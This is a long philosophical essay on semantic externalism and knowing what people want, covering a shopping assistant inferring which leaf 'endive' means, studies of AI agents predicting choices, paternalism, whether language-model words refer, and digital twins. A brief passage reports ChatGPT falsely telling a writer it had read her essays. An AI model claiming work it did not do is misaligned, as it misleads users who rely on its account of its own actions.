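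The reply works for Mrs Malaprop, who has her own idea of what she is saying, but Child's point is stronger when a speaker has no such idea. A tourist who reads "andouillette" off a French menu and says "I want the andouillette" intends to get whatever the restaurant calls by that name. The waiter knows better than the tourist which dish that is. Ruth is somewhere in between, since she defers to the people around her but also has years of experience with salads.

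Even where the presumption holds, the neighbour can't use it to work out which leaf to buy. He can be sure that Ruth knows what she means and still not know it himself. Davidson says that hearers work out what a speaker means from clues such as the speaker's actions, other words, education and birthplace. Birthplace is an especially useful clue when someone says "endive" in Britain.

### Working out which leaf to buy

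Invented numbers can illustrate this kind of reasoning. Suppose Walt, an American who has lived in Leeds for some years, gives an online shopping assistant a list that includes "endive". Unlike Ruth, he can tell the two leaves apart by sight, but he has never noticed that the British name them differently. Based on his background, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 that he uses the word in its American sense, for the pale leaf, and 0.3 that he now uses it in its British sense, for the curly one.

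The assistant also has a record of a choice he made. Last month he wanted what he calls endive, and the shop showed him photographs of both leaves without their names. He picked the pale one. Suppose the probability that he would do this is 0.9 if he uses the word in the American sense, and 0.2 if he uses it in the British sense, since people sometimes click on the wrong picture or fancy a change. The calculation has three steps:

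1. The probability that he uses the American sense and picks the pale leaf is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
2. The probability that he uses the British sense and picks the pale leaf is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
3. He did pick the pale leaf, so the probability of the American sense is now 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91.

If he had picked the curly leaf, the same reasoning would have lowered the probability to about 0.23.

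The choice is informative because it is four and a half times as likely under one sense of the word as under the other. A past choice is evidence of what someone means by a word only if they could tell the options apart. Ruth doesn't know what either plant looks like, so she would be as likely to pick the pale leaf whichever sense she used, and a similar choice by her would leave the probability at 0.7.

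### When to ask and how

The assistant could also just ask Walt, "Do you want endive?" Suppose the probability that he says yes is 0.95 whichever sense he uses. Then his answer doesn't change the probability that he uses the American sense. His answer would be correct either way, like those of Davidson's twins. Repeating the question or asking Walt whether he is certain wouldn't help either.

But the question does bear on the second step. Suppose Walt wrote his list a week ago, and the probability that he still wants endive is 0.8. Then the probability that he wants the pale leaf today is about 0.8 × 0.91, or 0.73. If he confirms that he still wants endive, that probability goes back up to about 0.91. His answer removes the doubt about whether he wants endive, but not about which leaf he means by the word.

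To remove that doubt, the assistant has to ask a question that people who use the word differently would answer differently. It could show Walt the two photographs. That wouldn't work for Ruth, but the assistant could ask her where she last had the salad she has in mind. If she says her grandmother used to make it in Ohio, she probably means the pale leaf. In both cases the assistant identifies the leaf by something other than its name.

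Whether the assistant should ask Walt depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the wrong leaf would cost him £3 in money and annoyance, an interruption would cost him 50p, and his answer would settle the matter. Before the assistant looks at his past choice, it has a 30% chance of buying the wrong leaf, so the expected cost of guessing is 90p and it should ask. After it looks, the chance falls to about 9% and the expected cost to 26p, so it should buy the pale leaf without asking. But if Walt has guests coming and the wrong leaf would spoil a £30 dinner, the expected cost is about £2.60 even after it looks, so it should ask.

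Asking is also better when the person's tastes may have changed since the recorded choices. The question might give Walt a new want, but this does no harm when the aim is to buy something he will be glad to have tonight.

### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

Walt's past choice helps because it avoids an ambiguous word. Choices can also be a better guide than statements when none of the words is ambiguous. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two as guides for an AI agent, a program that makes decisions on someone's behalf. They analysed results from 267 adults in the United States, who each chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote an instruction telling an agent how to make such choices for them. The participants could look back at their choices while writing. Later they made 13 more similar choices.

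For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents, both using Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent was given only the participant's first 13 choices, and the other was given only the participant's written instruction. Both predicted the later choices. Participants could win a bonus from a lottery that one of the agents picked for them, so they had a reason to write a good instruction.

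The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent that read the instruction was right 71% of the time. An agent with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, partly because some of the lotteries were clearly better than their alternatives. So the instructions helped, and the choices helped slightly more, by less than half a decision in 13. But the choices took little effort to collect, and two of them, from suitable pairs of lotteries, were enough to match the whole instruction.

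Ellis and Huang then had Claude write an instruction from each participant's first 13 choices, using the same information the participant had. An agent given these instructions was right 73% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy when given the choices themselves. So it was possible to write what the agent needed to know in English, but participants had trouble doing it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's 1,546.

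The gap was largest for people whose choices often departed from the standard theory of rational choice. Someone might, for example, prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the theory implies that the preference should stay the same. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. For participants who showed no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

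These participants' difficulty was different from Ruth's. They saw each lottery as sums of money and probabilities, so an agent couldn't deliver a lookalike prize by mistake. A few may have meant something unusual by a word like "risk", which the experiment wouldn't have revealed. But the simpler explanation is that they left things out. Their failure was at the third step, because they knew what it was to want a larger prize or a better chance of winning but had trouble saying how much of one they would give up for the other.

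Ellis and Huang measured success by what participants later chose, which favours past choices over stated preferences if people make the same mistake twice. Someone might instruct the agent to always take the lottery with the higher average payment, then lose his nerve and take the safer one both times he chooses for himself. His instruction may describe what he wants better than his choices do. Ellis and Huang accept that when people's choices and statements conflict, for example because they are impatient, it can be unclear which shows their true preference.

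### What people say matters and what they reward

People often state their preferences much more vaguely than this, by naming qualities they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether people who give a quality higher priority also reward it more when they score an AI model's answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, in which 1,396 people rated how important it was to them that a model's answers have certain qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven of the qualities and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

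The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first used text features that a program could calculate. For factual and informative answers, the program counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safe answers it counted phrases expressing caution. On average across the seven qualities, each standard deviation of extra priority went with only 0.09 more rating points per standard deviation of the matching feature, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that had written the answer, the figure was 0.93, which was clearly different from zero.

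The second result suggests that the first came from a poor measure rather than a failure of content, in which people who said they wanted factual answers didn't know what they meant. Participants who wanted factual answers rewarded models that other people found factual, and a count of capital letters is a poor guide to that. Someone who used the count to choose answers for them would misjudge what would satisfy their want, which is an error at the fourth step.

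To check whether participants were just rewarding models that were good in general, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality. The average figure fell to -0.06. If participants had commonly meant by "factual" what others mean by "creative", their priorities would have matched other people's perceptions of the wrong quality. The participants therefore seem to have meant roughly the same things by these words.

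Chen and colleagues are more cautious about why the second measure worked better. It averages many people's opinions, so it may be less noisy than a feature of a single answer. Models that people thought were good in one respect also tended to seem good to them in others, which makes the qualities hard to distinguish. Neither problem is a reason to think participants didn't know what they meant.

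The survey also didn't ask participants about length, although answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't show who liked long answers. More concrete statements were informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

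Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Some may have wanted informative answers and taken length as a sign that an answer was informative. If so, they knew what they wanted but sometimes misjudged which answers would satisfy them, like the customer who wants an elm and points to a beech.

Past ratings were a poor guide to individual preferences. Chen and colleagues used half of a person's conversations to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and the estimates had almost no correlation with those from the other half. A model with no personal information put 65.8% of answer pairs in the order the person preferred. The most useful kinds of personal information, which included earlier comments about length and format, raised this by only 0.13 percentage points.

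This is consistent with Ellis and Huang's finding that two lottery choices can replace a written instruction, because their lotteries differed in only a few ways, which they had planned in advance, whereas two answers from AI models can differ in dozens of ways at once. A few choices between well-designed options can be more informative than a statement, even though a larger number of incidental choices can be less informative than a plain request for shorter answers.

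### Reporting a want and making a decision

Ellis and Huang also asked participants which agent should decide for them. Among participants for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Suppose an experimenter could see that someone had picked the worse agent. If that pick were only evidence of what would serve the participant best, the experimenter should quietly replace it, since the experimenter has better evidence. But the pick was also a decision that the participant had the standing to make, so it settled the matter whether or not they knew best.

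Groll (2012) explains the difference in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* with two patients who each need an operation to fit a feeding tube. Bob understands what his doctor tells him and refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Carl refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Both may end up without the tube because they don't want it.

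Their refusals still play different roles. Carl's refusal is one consideration among others in working out what is good for him. Operating against his will might do him more harm than good, and having some control over his life may be good for him in itself. Bob's refusal settles the decision, so the doctor shouldn't weigh it against the benefits of the tube. In Groll's terms, Carl's will can be "substantially decisive", but only Bob's is "structurally decisive".

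Groll contrasts Bob's authority with that of an expert on a question of fact. The more independent evidence we have that an expert's claim is false, the less reason the claim gives us to believe it, and if we know it is false, it gives us none. But we can have a reason to comply with a demand even when we know that complying will do no good. Ruth's "I want endive" can be both a claim and a demand. Evidence that she doesn't want endive weakens it as a report of what she wants, but not as an instruction to her neighbour.

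Giving someone what they want is therefore not enough to respect their standing. Groll imagines Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering what he wants. Ernest had been desperately hoping she would, but Groll thinks she still shows a paternalistic attitude, because his will made no difference to what she did. If Ruth tells her neighbour that she would rather choose the leaf herself, but he works out which one she wants and buys it, he makes a similar mistake.

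Standing doesn't remove the need for interpretation, because an instruction has a content too. If Ruth asks for endive and her neighbour works out that she means the pale leaf, he carries out her instruction by buying that leaf, even if the sign above it says "chicory". If he brings spinach because he thinks she would enjoy it more, he overrides her. Someone can disguise overriding a person as interpretation by claiming to know what they really meant. A good safeguard is to tell the person about the ambiguity and let them answer, as Ruth's neighbour could by telling her about the two leaves and asking which she wants.

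### Whether not knowing what one wants should limit the right to decide

Carl's case suggests that knowledge and standing can't be entirely separate. He lacks the standing to refuse the operation partly because he doesn't understand what he is refusing. Groll also thinks a person's authority doesn't fully explain what makes some paternalism wrong, and prefers an account based on sound judgment. If standing depends on understanding, and externalism shows that people can't distinguish what they want from lookalikes, then perhaps everyone's standing is in doubt.

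Bob needs to understand what the tube is for, how risky the operation is and what will happen without it, but he doesn't need to be able to tell the tube from every possible lookalike. Sometimes a lookalike is available and the difference matters, as when the same name refers to different drugs in different countries. The doctor should then explain the difference, which gives the patient a better basis for the decision and still leaves it to him.

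Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that being competent gives a person two distinct rights, a power to change what others may do to them (for example, by consenting) and a claim against paternalism. If these rights have separate grounds, a misunderstanding could undermine one without the other. When Bert asks his doctor to treat the arthritis in his thigh, he might not have given her permission to treat anything, because he has no arthritis there. Even so, she has to tell him what she has found and ask again, rather than treat the thigh as she thinks best.

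A different argument for limiting people's standing concerns how they came to want something. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the idea that consent is extremely important and often suspicious. One reason for suspicion is that people with few options sometimes come to want only what they can get, which philosophers call having adaptive preferences. A woman whose family would never have let her study may sincerely say she doesn't want to. The worry is serious, but it is about the origin of her preference rather than its content. She may know exactly what she wants, and a critic who thinks her circumstances have distorted it can agree that she has reported it correctly.

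Doctors may also be tempted to intervene when a patient's choice conflicts with the patient's professed values. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote that one such patient, Lazaroff, "chose badly", and suggested that doctors may sometimes step in. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* warns against taking this too far, because people can choose against their own values and still exercise their autonomy. Slow switching gives another reason for caution, since Ruth's preferences between endive and spinach only seemed to conflict. Before anyone treats a conflict between two statements as a sign of poor judgment, they should check that the words meant the same thing both times.

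The strongest reason not to let better evidence take away a person's standing is that people would then have very little standing left. According to Groll, Seana Shiffrin holds that someone can act paternalistically just because they know better than another person how to do something that is up to that person. On her view, knowing better is a typical motive for paternalism, so it can't also excuse it. Standing may not depend on people being good at governing themselves. *Autonomy and Settling* defends adults' exemption from paternalism by appealing to their well-being, and this defence is meant to hold even if we are broadly sceptical about their capacity for autonomy. If that argument works, doubts about whether people know their own wants wouldn't be enough to remove the exemption.

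It seems reasonable to let ignorance limit a person's standing only when information wouldn't remove it. Ruth, Walt and Bert can each make an informed decision once someone explains what their words refer to or what is wrong with Bert's thigh. Carl can't, because he wouldn't understand or believe the explanation. By this test, the ignorance that externalism adds almost never justifies taking a decision away from someone. It does give others a duty to explain before acting, at least when a mistake would be serious.

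The test doesn't help when nobody can ask the person, as when an unconscious patient needs surgery or when Margaret's doctors have to interpret her old directive. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes two concerns that people group together under autonomy, sovereignty (roughly, having the final say) and nonalienation (roughly, not being estranged from how one's life goes). If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, evidence about what she would have said can help doctors choose a treatment that fits her values. This serves nonalienation, but she hasn't exercised her sovereignty, because the doctors made the decision. Margaret did exercise hers when she signed the directive, so her doctors should work out what she decided and carry it out.

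## Whether an AI could know what a person wants better than the person does

Nobody gains the standing to decide for Ruth just by knowing better than she does what she wants. Whether an AI model could know better is therefore a question about knowledge alone, and the answer depends on what there is to know. A model might be better or worse placed than Ruth to know:

- what her present desire is about
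- whether it is the same as a desire she had earlier
- what would satisfy it
- whether she wants the thing at all
- what she will choose

Anyone who doubts that AI models have beliefs, and so doubts that they can know anything, can ask instead whether the model or Ruth gives the right answer more reliably.

### A record that fits both twins

Imagine that Adam and Twin Adam each talk to an AI assistant every day for years. Each assistant's only information about its user is a complete record of what he says and how he moves.

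1. The twins say the same words and make the same movements, so the two records are identical.
2. If externalism is true, Adam wants water and Twin Adam wants twater.
3. Any conclusion that follows from Adam's record about what he wants follows equally from Twin Adam's.
4. So nobody could tell from the record alone whether its subject wanted water or twater.

Greater intelligence or a longer record wouldn't help. The record is equally likely whether the user wants water or twater, so it can't shift the probabilities as Walt's choice of photograph did. An assistant that started with a probability of 0.5 for each liquid would still be at 0.5 after a million messages. A brain scan wouldn't help either, because the twins match on the inside.

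A chemical analysis of the tap water would settle the matter. Adam can't discover what is in his lakes by introspection, nor can an assistant by studying him. But an assistant could know many relevant facts, such as what the local water contains, how each region uses a word, and where its user has lived and when, and it could easily know more of them than the user does.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that people judge what others refer to by what they publicly say and do, such as how they answer questions, draw distinctions and accept corrections. The twins would do all of this identically. Such evidence is normally enough to judge reference because speakers and listeners already share most of their surroundings.

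Real people's records are also much more revealing than the twins'. Ruth's messages mention prices in pounds and the friends she has dinner with, so a model could infer where she lives and who she talks to. Her words and choices can therefore help show which leaf she wants, partly because they are evidence about her surroundings. More messages that fitted both leaves equally well would not help.

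Macdonald describes another way an observer might know more than the thinker. Someone tries to think about "that tiger" when there is no tiger in front of her. On the kind of externalism that John McDowell defends, she can't have a thought about that particular tiger, although it seems to her that she does. Similarly, a shopper might point at what looks like a cake in a bakery window and say "I want that one" when she is looking at a trick of the light. An AI assistant with a camera behind the counter could know that there was no cake there, and so that she had no desire for that particular cake, although she would still want cake.

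McDowell accepts that someone else may know his mind "better than I do in a certain respect", and doesn't find this troubling. The shopper can't be wrong about how things seem to her, but the assistant may know whether things really are that way. Macdonald thinks McDowell still has to explain why the shopper has any special authority about what she is thinking.

### What the person gets right without interpreting anything

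When Adam says "I want water", he uses the same concept in the report as in the want, so he gets the content right wherever he lives. The assistant, however much chemistry it knows, has to interpret him, and it can go wrong if any of the information it relies on is false. If a database wrongly lists Walt as a lifelong resident of Leeds, his shopping assistant may conclude that he wants the curly leaf, but Walt's own statement "I want endive" is correct whatever the database contains.

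This advantage doesn't guarantee that Adam wants water at all, or help him tell water from twater. It is also less secure for someone like Ruth, who may have two concepts for one word. Adam is better placed to say what he wants, but an assistant with the right facts is better placed to pick out the liquid that fulfils that want.

An assistant could make its own report nearly as safe by saying that Adam wants what he calls "water". That would be true on either planet, but no one could tell from it which liquid to bring him.

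### Comparing a person and an AI

The assistant's advantage is clearest in telling whether a desire has changed. Ruth has only her memory, which can't reveal the switch. A model with her messages from Ohio and Britain, each marked with its date and place, could work out that she used "endive" for different leaves. But it can do this only for wants that left some record. If Ruth wanted endive on her last evening in Ohio and never told anyone, only she can remember it.

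A model may also have expert knowledge that people often lack about what would satisfy their desires. But a person may have requirements they have never mentioned. Ruth's model could know everything about both leaves without knowing that the salad has to be like her grandmother's.

A person is usually better placed than an AI to know whether they want something at all. Katherine, who wondered whether she wanted a second child, could draw on her daydreams and flashes of envy. A model would have her searches and purchases. If she kept looking at prams, it might infer that she wanted a child, perhaps sooner than she did, but she might have been looking for a friend's present. If Baker is right that a person's answer can help to make itself true, Katherine can also help settle the question by answering it, while the model's answer would have no such effect unless she accepted it.

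A model can learn from someone's past choices to predict their next one well, though the person can sometimes predict it better just by making a decision. But predicting a choice correctly doesn't always mean knowing what the person wants. A model could predict with near certainty that Ruth will take the curly leaf from the British greengrocer's shelf, even when she wants a different leaf, the one she ate as a child.

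| What there is to know | The person's source | The AI's source | Who is usually better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a present desire is about | Using the same concept in the report as in the desire | The person's words, with facts about their surroundings and community | The person, for reporting it; the AI, for telling it from a lookalike, if its facts are right |
| Whether it matches an earlier desire | Memory | Dated records of what they said and where | The AI, if the records exist |
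| What would satisfy it | Experience and unspoken requirements | Expert knowledge | The AI for technical matters, the person for taste |
| Whether it is a desire | Feelings, imagination and making up their mind | Searches, purchases and other behaviour | The person |
| What they will choose | Their intentions | Past choices, theirs and other people's | The person once they have decided; before that, either |

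### Whether the AI's words refer to anything

A model that has worked out what Walt wants will usually give its answer in words, such as "Walt wants endive". This report is correct only if the model's word "endive" refers to the same leaf as Walt's. Some philosophers doubt that the words of a language model, a system trained to predict text, refer to anything. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch recounts Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It learns to use "coconut" just as they do, but Bender and Koller say it still wouldn't know what the word means, because it can't connect the word to the world.

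Externalists can reply that, on their view, a word's reference doesn't depend on what its user knows. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke who sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke's only information about Peano comes from one sentence he has read, which is false because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still said something about Peano, though it is false, while the ants have said nothing, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The text a model is trained on has the same history, so the model's words may refer too, if the model counts as part of that community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does.

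Membership in a linguistic community may require an intention. Saul Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly warn against making membership too easy, because Putnam thought speakers had to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers.

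In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) drop Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to continue a word's existing use. They hold that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Koch keeps Kripke's framework but argues that the intention is only a means of keeping a word's reference constant. People need it because they are free to use a name in a new way. Engineers design language models to use words as their training texts do, and Koch thinks this design also keeps reference constant.

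Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial, partly because models process words so differently from people. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim is about what the models do, not how they do it. He adds that Green's alternative, which requires little more than sensitivity to grammar, makes reference too easy, since if he made up the name "Buguhajorishka", he wouldn't be referring to a stranger who happened to have it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, another reply to Koch, maintains that ChatGPT's outputs lack even a remote intention to refer.

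Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the externalist defence altogether. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on her intention. They argue that a language model has no such intention and that it encodes "bat" the same way in either case. The second claim is true at most of the model's initial encoding of the word. Its later calculations take the surrounding words into account, and Rhee notes that models can distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. But distinguishing two uses of a word doesn't show that either use refers to anything.

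Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal settings as a model trained on English. They use this case against Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), that a model's outputs could get their meaning from its training data, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Lederman and Mahowald think this works because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns.

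Much like Adam and his twin, the two models in this story match on the inside but learned their words in different communities, so an externalist can say that their words refer to different things. The story may count against Lederman and Mahowald, but not against Mandelkern and Linzen, who never claimed that a word's reference has to make a difference inside the model.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) think that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not the chatbot has a mind or intentions. In one of their examples, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, though it hadn't retrieved them. We can call that statement false only if we treat it as meaning something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that it is false only under the meaning Guinzburg gave it. They hold that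 readers give a model's outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and that people can learn a lot this way.

Both sides therefore agree that Walt could learn something useful from the sentence "You want the pale leaf". Their dispute matters more when the model and its user come from communities that use a word differently.

### A model from one community and a speaker from another

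Joan has lived in Yorkshire all her life and uses an assistant that learned English mostly from American texts. She types "I want endive", meaning the curly leaf. The assistant replies "You want endive" and orders the pale leaf that Americans call endive. The order is wrong on any view, but philosophers would disagree about whether the reply was also wrong.

On Cappelen and Dever's principle, the assistant's word "endive" probably refers to the pale leaf, because most of the assistant's information about "endive" came from American writers. If so, its reply is false, even though Joan's similar statement was true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a reason to doubt this result. If most of a model's information about "Muhammad" came from texts about a famous boxer, the principle implies that the model is talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Reference seems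 to depend on the conversation as well as the training.

Koch suggests something similar, that a chatbot could take a name from a user's message and inherit its reference from the user. The inherited reference would last only for that conversation, because most chatbots don't add users' messages to their training data. If the same can happen with a word the chatbot already has, the assistant correctly reported that Joan wanted the curly leaf, but it ordered a different one.

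Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could make the reference of some of their words indeterminate. They think the same is true of people to a lesser degree. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar example, "There is something in the boot", which is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They think only the speaker's intention can determine whether the sentence is Canadian or British English. If they are right, nothing determines which leaf the assistant's reply was about.

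Joan can't detect the mistake by checking the reply, because she reads "You want endive" as British English and agrees with it. She discovers the mistake only when the wrong leaf arrives. The assistant may know far more botany than her greengrocer and still be worse at working out what she wants, because the greengrocer uses the word as she does. To avoid the mistake, the assistant would have to find out how she uses the word or confirm the order with a photograph.

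Models' outputs may also change what a community's words mean. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that the debate about whether models get their meanings from a community leaves this question open. If Joan discussed recipes with the assistant for years and gradually stopped talking about them with other people, she might go through a slow switch without leaving Yorkshire. The assistant's original interpretation of her would then become correct. But if she went on shopping and cooking with her neighbours, her word would probably keep its British meaning.

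### How well models predict people's answers

Researchers have tested models that try to predict what particular people would say or choose. Some are called digital twins because each one represents a single person and uses many of that person's earlier answers.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, in which models used interviews and surveys to predict people's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models matched participants' answers 86% as often as the participants matched their own when asked the same questions twice. For example, if a participant gave the same answer 80% of the time, a model at that level would be right about 69% of the time.

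The second result comes from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person. Its basic twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 87.7% of the human baseline. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested digital twins of people who do online surveys for pay. On a seven-point scale, the twins' predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points. The model answered in the person's place only when it was more than 75% confident. It did so for about half of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points. An error of one point is enough to turn mild agreement into neutrality. Always guessing the middle of the scale would give an average error of about 1.71 points if people's answers were evenly spread,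 and less if they clustered near the middle.

Predictions matter most when the person can't say what they want. Relatives often have to make medical decisions for someone who has lost the capacity to decide. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that under the usual standard, called substituted judgment, they should try to decide as the patient would have. It adds that relatives are often wrong about what the patient would have wanted and find the task very stressful.

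*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to compare how well models and people's partners predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts such as age, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. All three did better than the partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive that figure is depends on how evenly opinion was divided. If 60% of people wanted resuscitation, for example, always predicting yes would be right 60% of the time.

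Some researchers have proposed going further and training a language model on everything a patient has written. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if these writings reveal what the patient wants, doctors can read them directly, with more of their context, and if they don't, the model will give a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want.

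This may underestimate what a model could do with weak evidence. Hundreds of small remarks across thirty years of emails could together make it likely that a person has a certain preference, even though none of them states it and no doctor has time to read them all. But externalism gives a further reason to keep the originals. A model trained on all of Margaret's writings might blend what she meant by "arthritis" before her move with what she meant afterwards. Her directive, which records when and where she signed it, would help her doctors tell the two meanings apart.

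Preferences can also change after a model has learned them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life treatment in unpredictable ways. A model could be right about what someone now wants for their future but wrong about what they will want when the time comes, and so could the person or their relatives.

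### What a test would need to show

Every test described so far scored predictions against people's own answers. The Swiss study scored partners' predictions the same way, as a baseline for the models. These tests could therefore show that a model was more accurate than a person's husband or wife, but not more accurate than the person, because they counted any prediction that differed from the person's answer as wrong.

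If a model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers is divided by that person's own consistency over time, the model could in principle score above 100%. Suppose someone's preferences never change, but she gives the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in ten, at random. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time, because she is right both times in 81% of cases and wrong both times in 1%. A model that always gave her real preference would match her answers 90% of the time, which is about 110% of her own consistency.

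Such a score would be some evidence that the model was better than any one of her answers. None of the digital twins described above came close. Even a higher score couldn't show that she was wrong about something she consistently said, because repeating her mistake would raise the model's score.

These tests also can't detect differences in content. If Adam and Twin Adam filled in the same questionnaire, both would agree with "I want to drink more water". A digital twin built from Adam's answers would predict Twin Adam's perfectly, though the two men want different liquids.

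*From Weights to Words* (2026) asked participants to judge a description of their preferences that a model had inferred from their choices. In one version of the experiment, participants could remove inferences they rejected. Such a description can include things people hadn't said about themselves. But people still judge whether to accept it, and they may accept a flattering description or reject an accurate one.

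Asking people to respond to a model's suggestions could also change what they want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an AI agent that recommends whether its user should have resuscitation in various medical scenarios. The agent is instructed to begin its recommendation with "I think you would choose", give its reasons, and learn from the user's feedback. A user who revised a preference after reading those reasons might have discovered what she had wanted all along, or formed a new preference in response to the agent.

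A fairer test would record what a person says they want and what the model predicts they want, then give the person the information they lacked. In Walt's case, someone could show him both leaves, explain how the British name them, and ask which he had meant. If he chose the leaf the model had predicted, rather than the one his shopping list would have got him in Leeds, that would be evidence that the model had been better able to identify what he wanted. He shouldn't see the prediction before answering, because it might influence him.

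This kind of test works for content and satisfaction because someone can supply the missing fact. It would be much harder to run for Katherine, because if a model concluded that she wanted another child and she denied it, no dictionary or photograph could show which of them was right.
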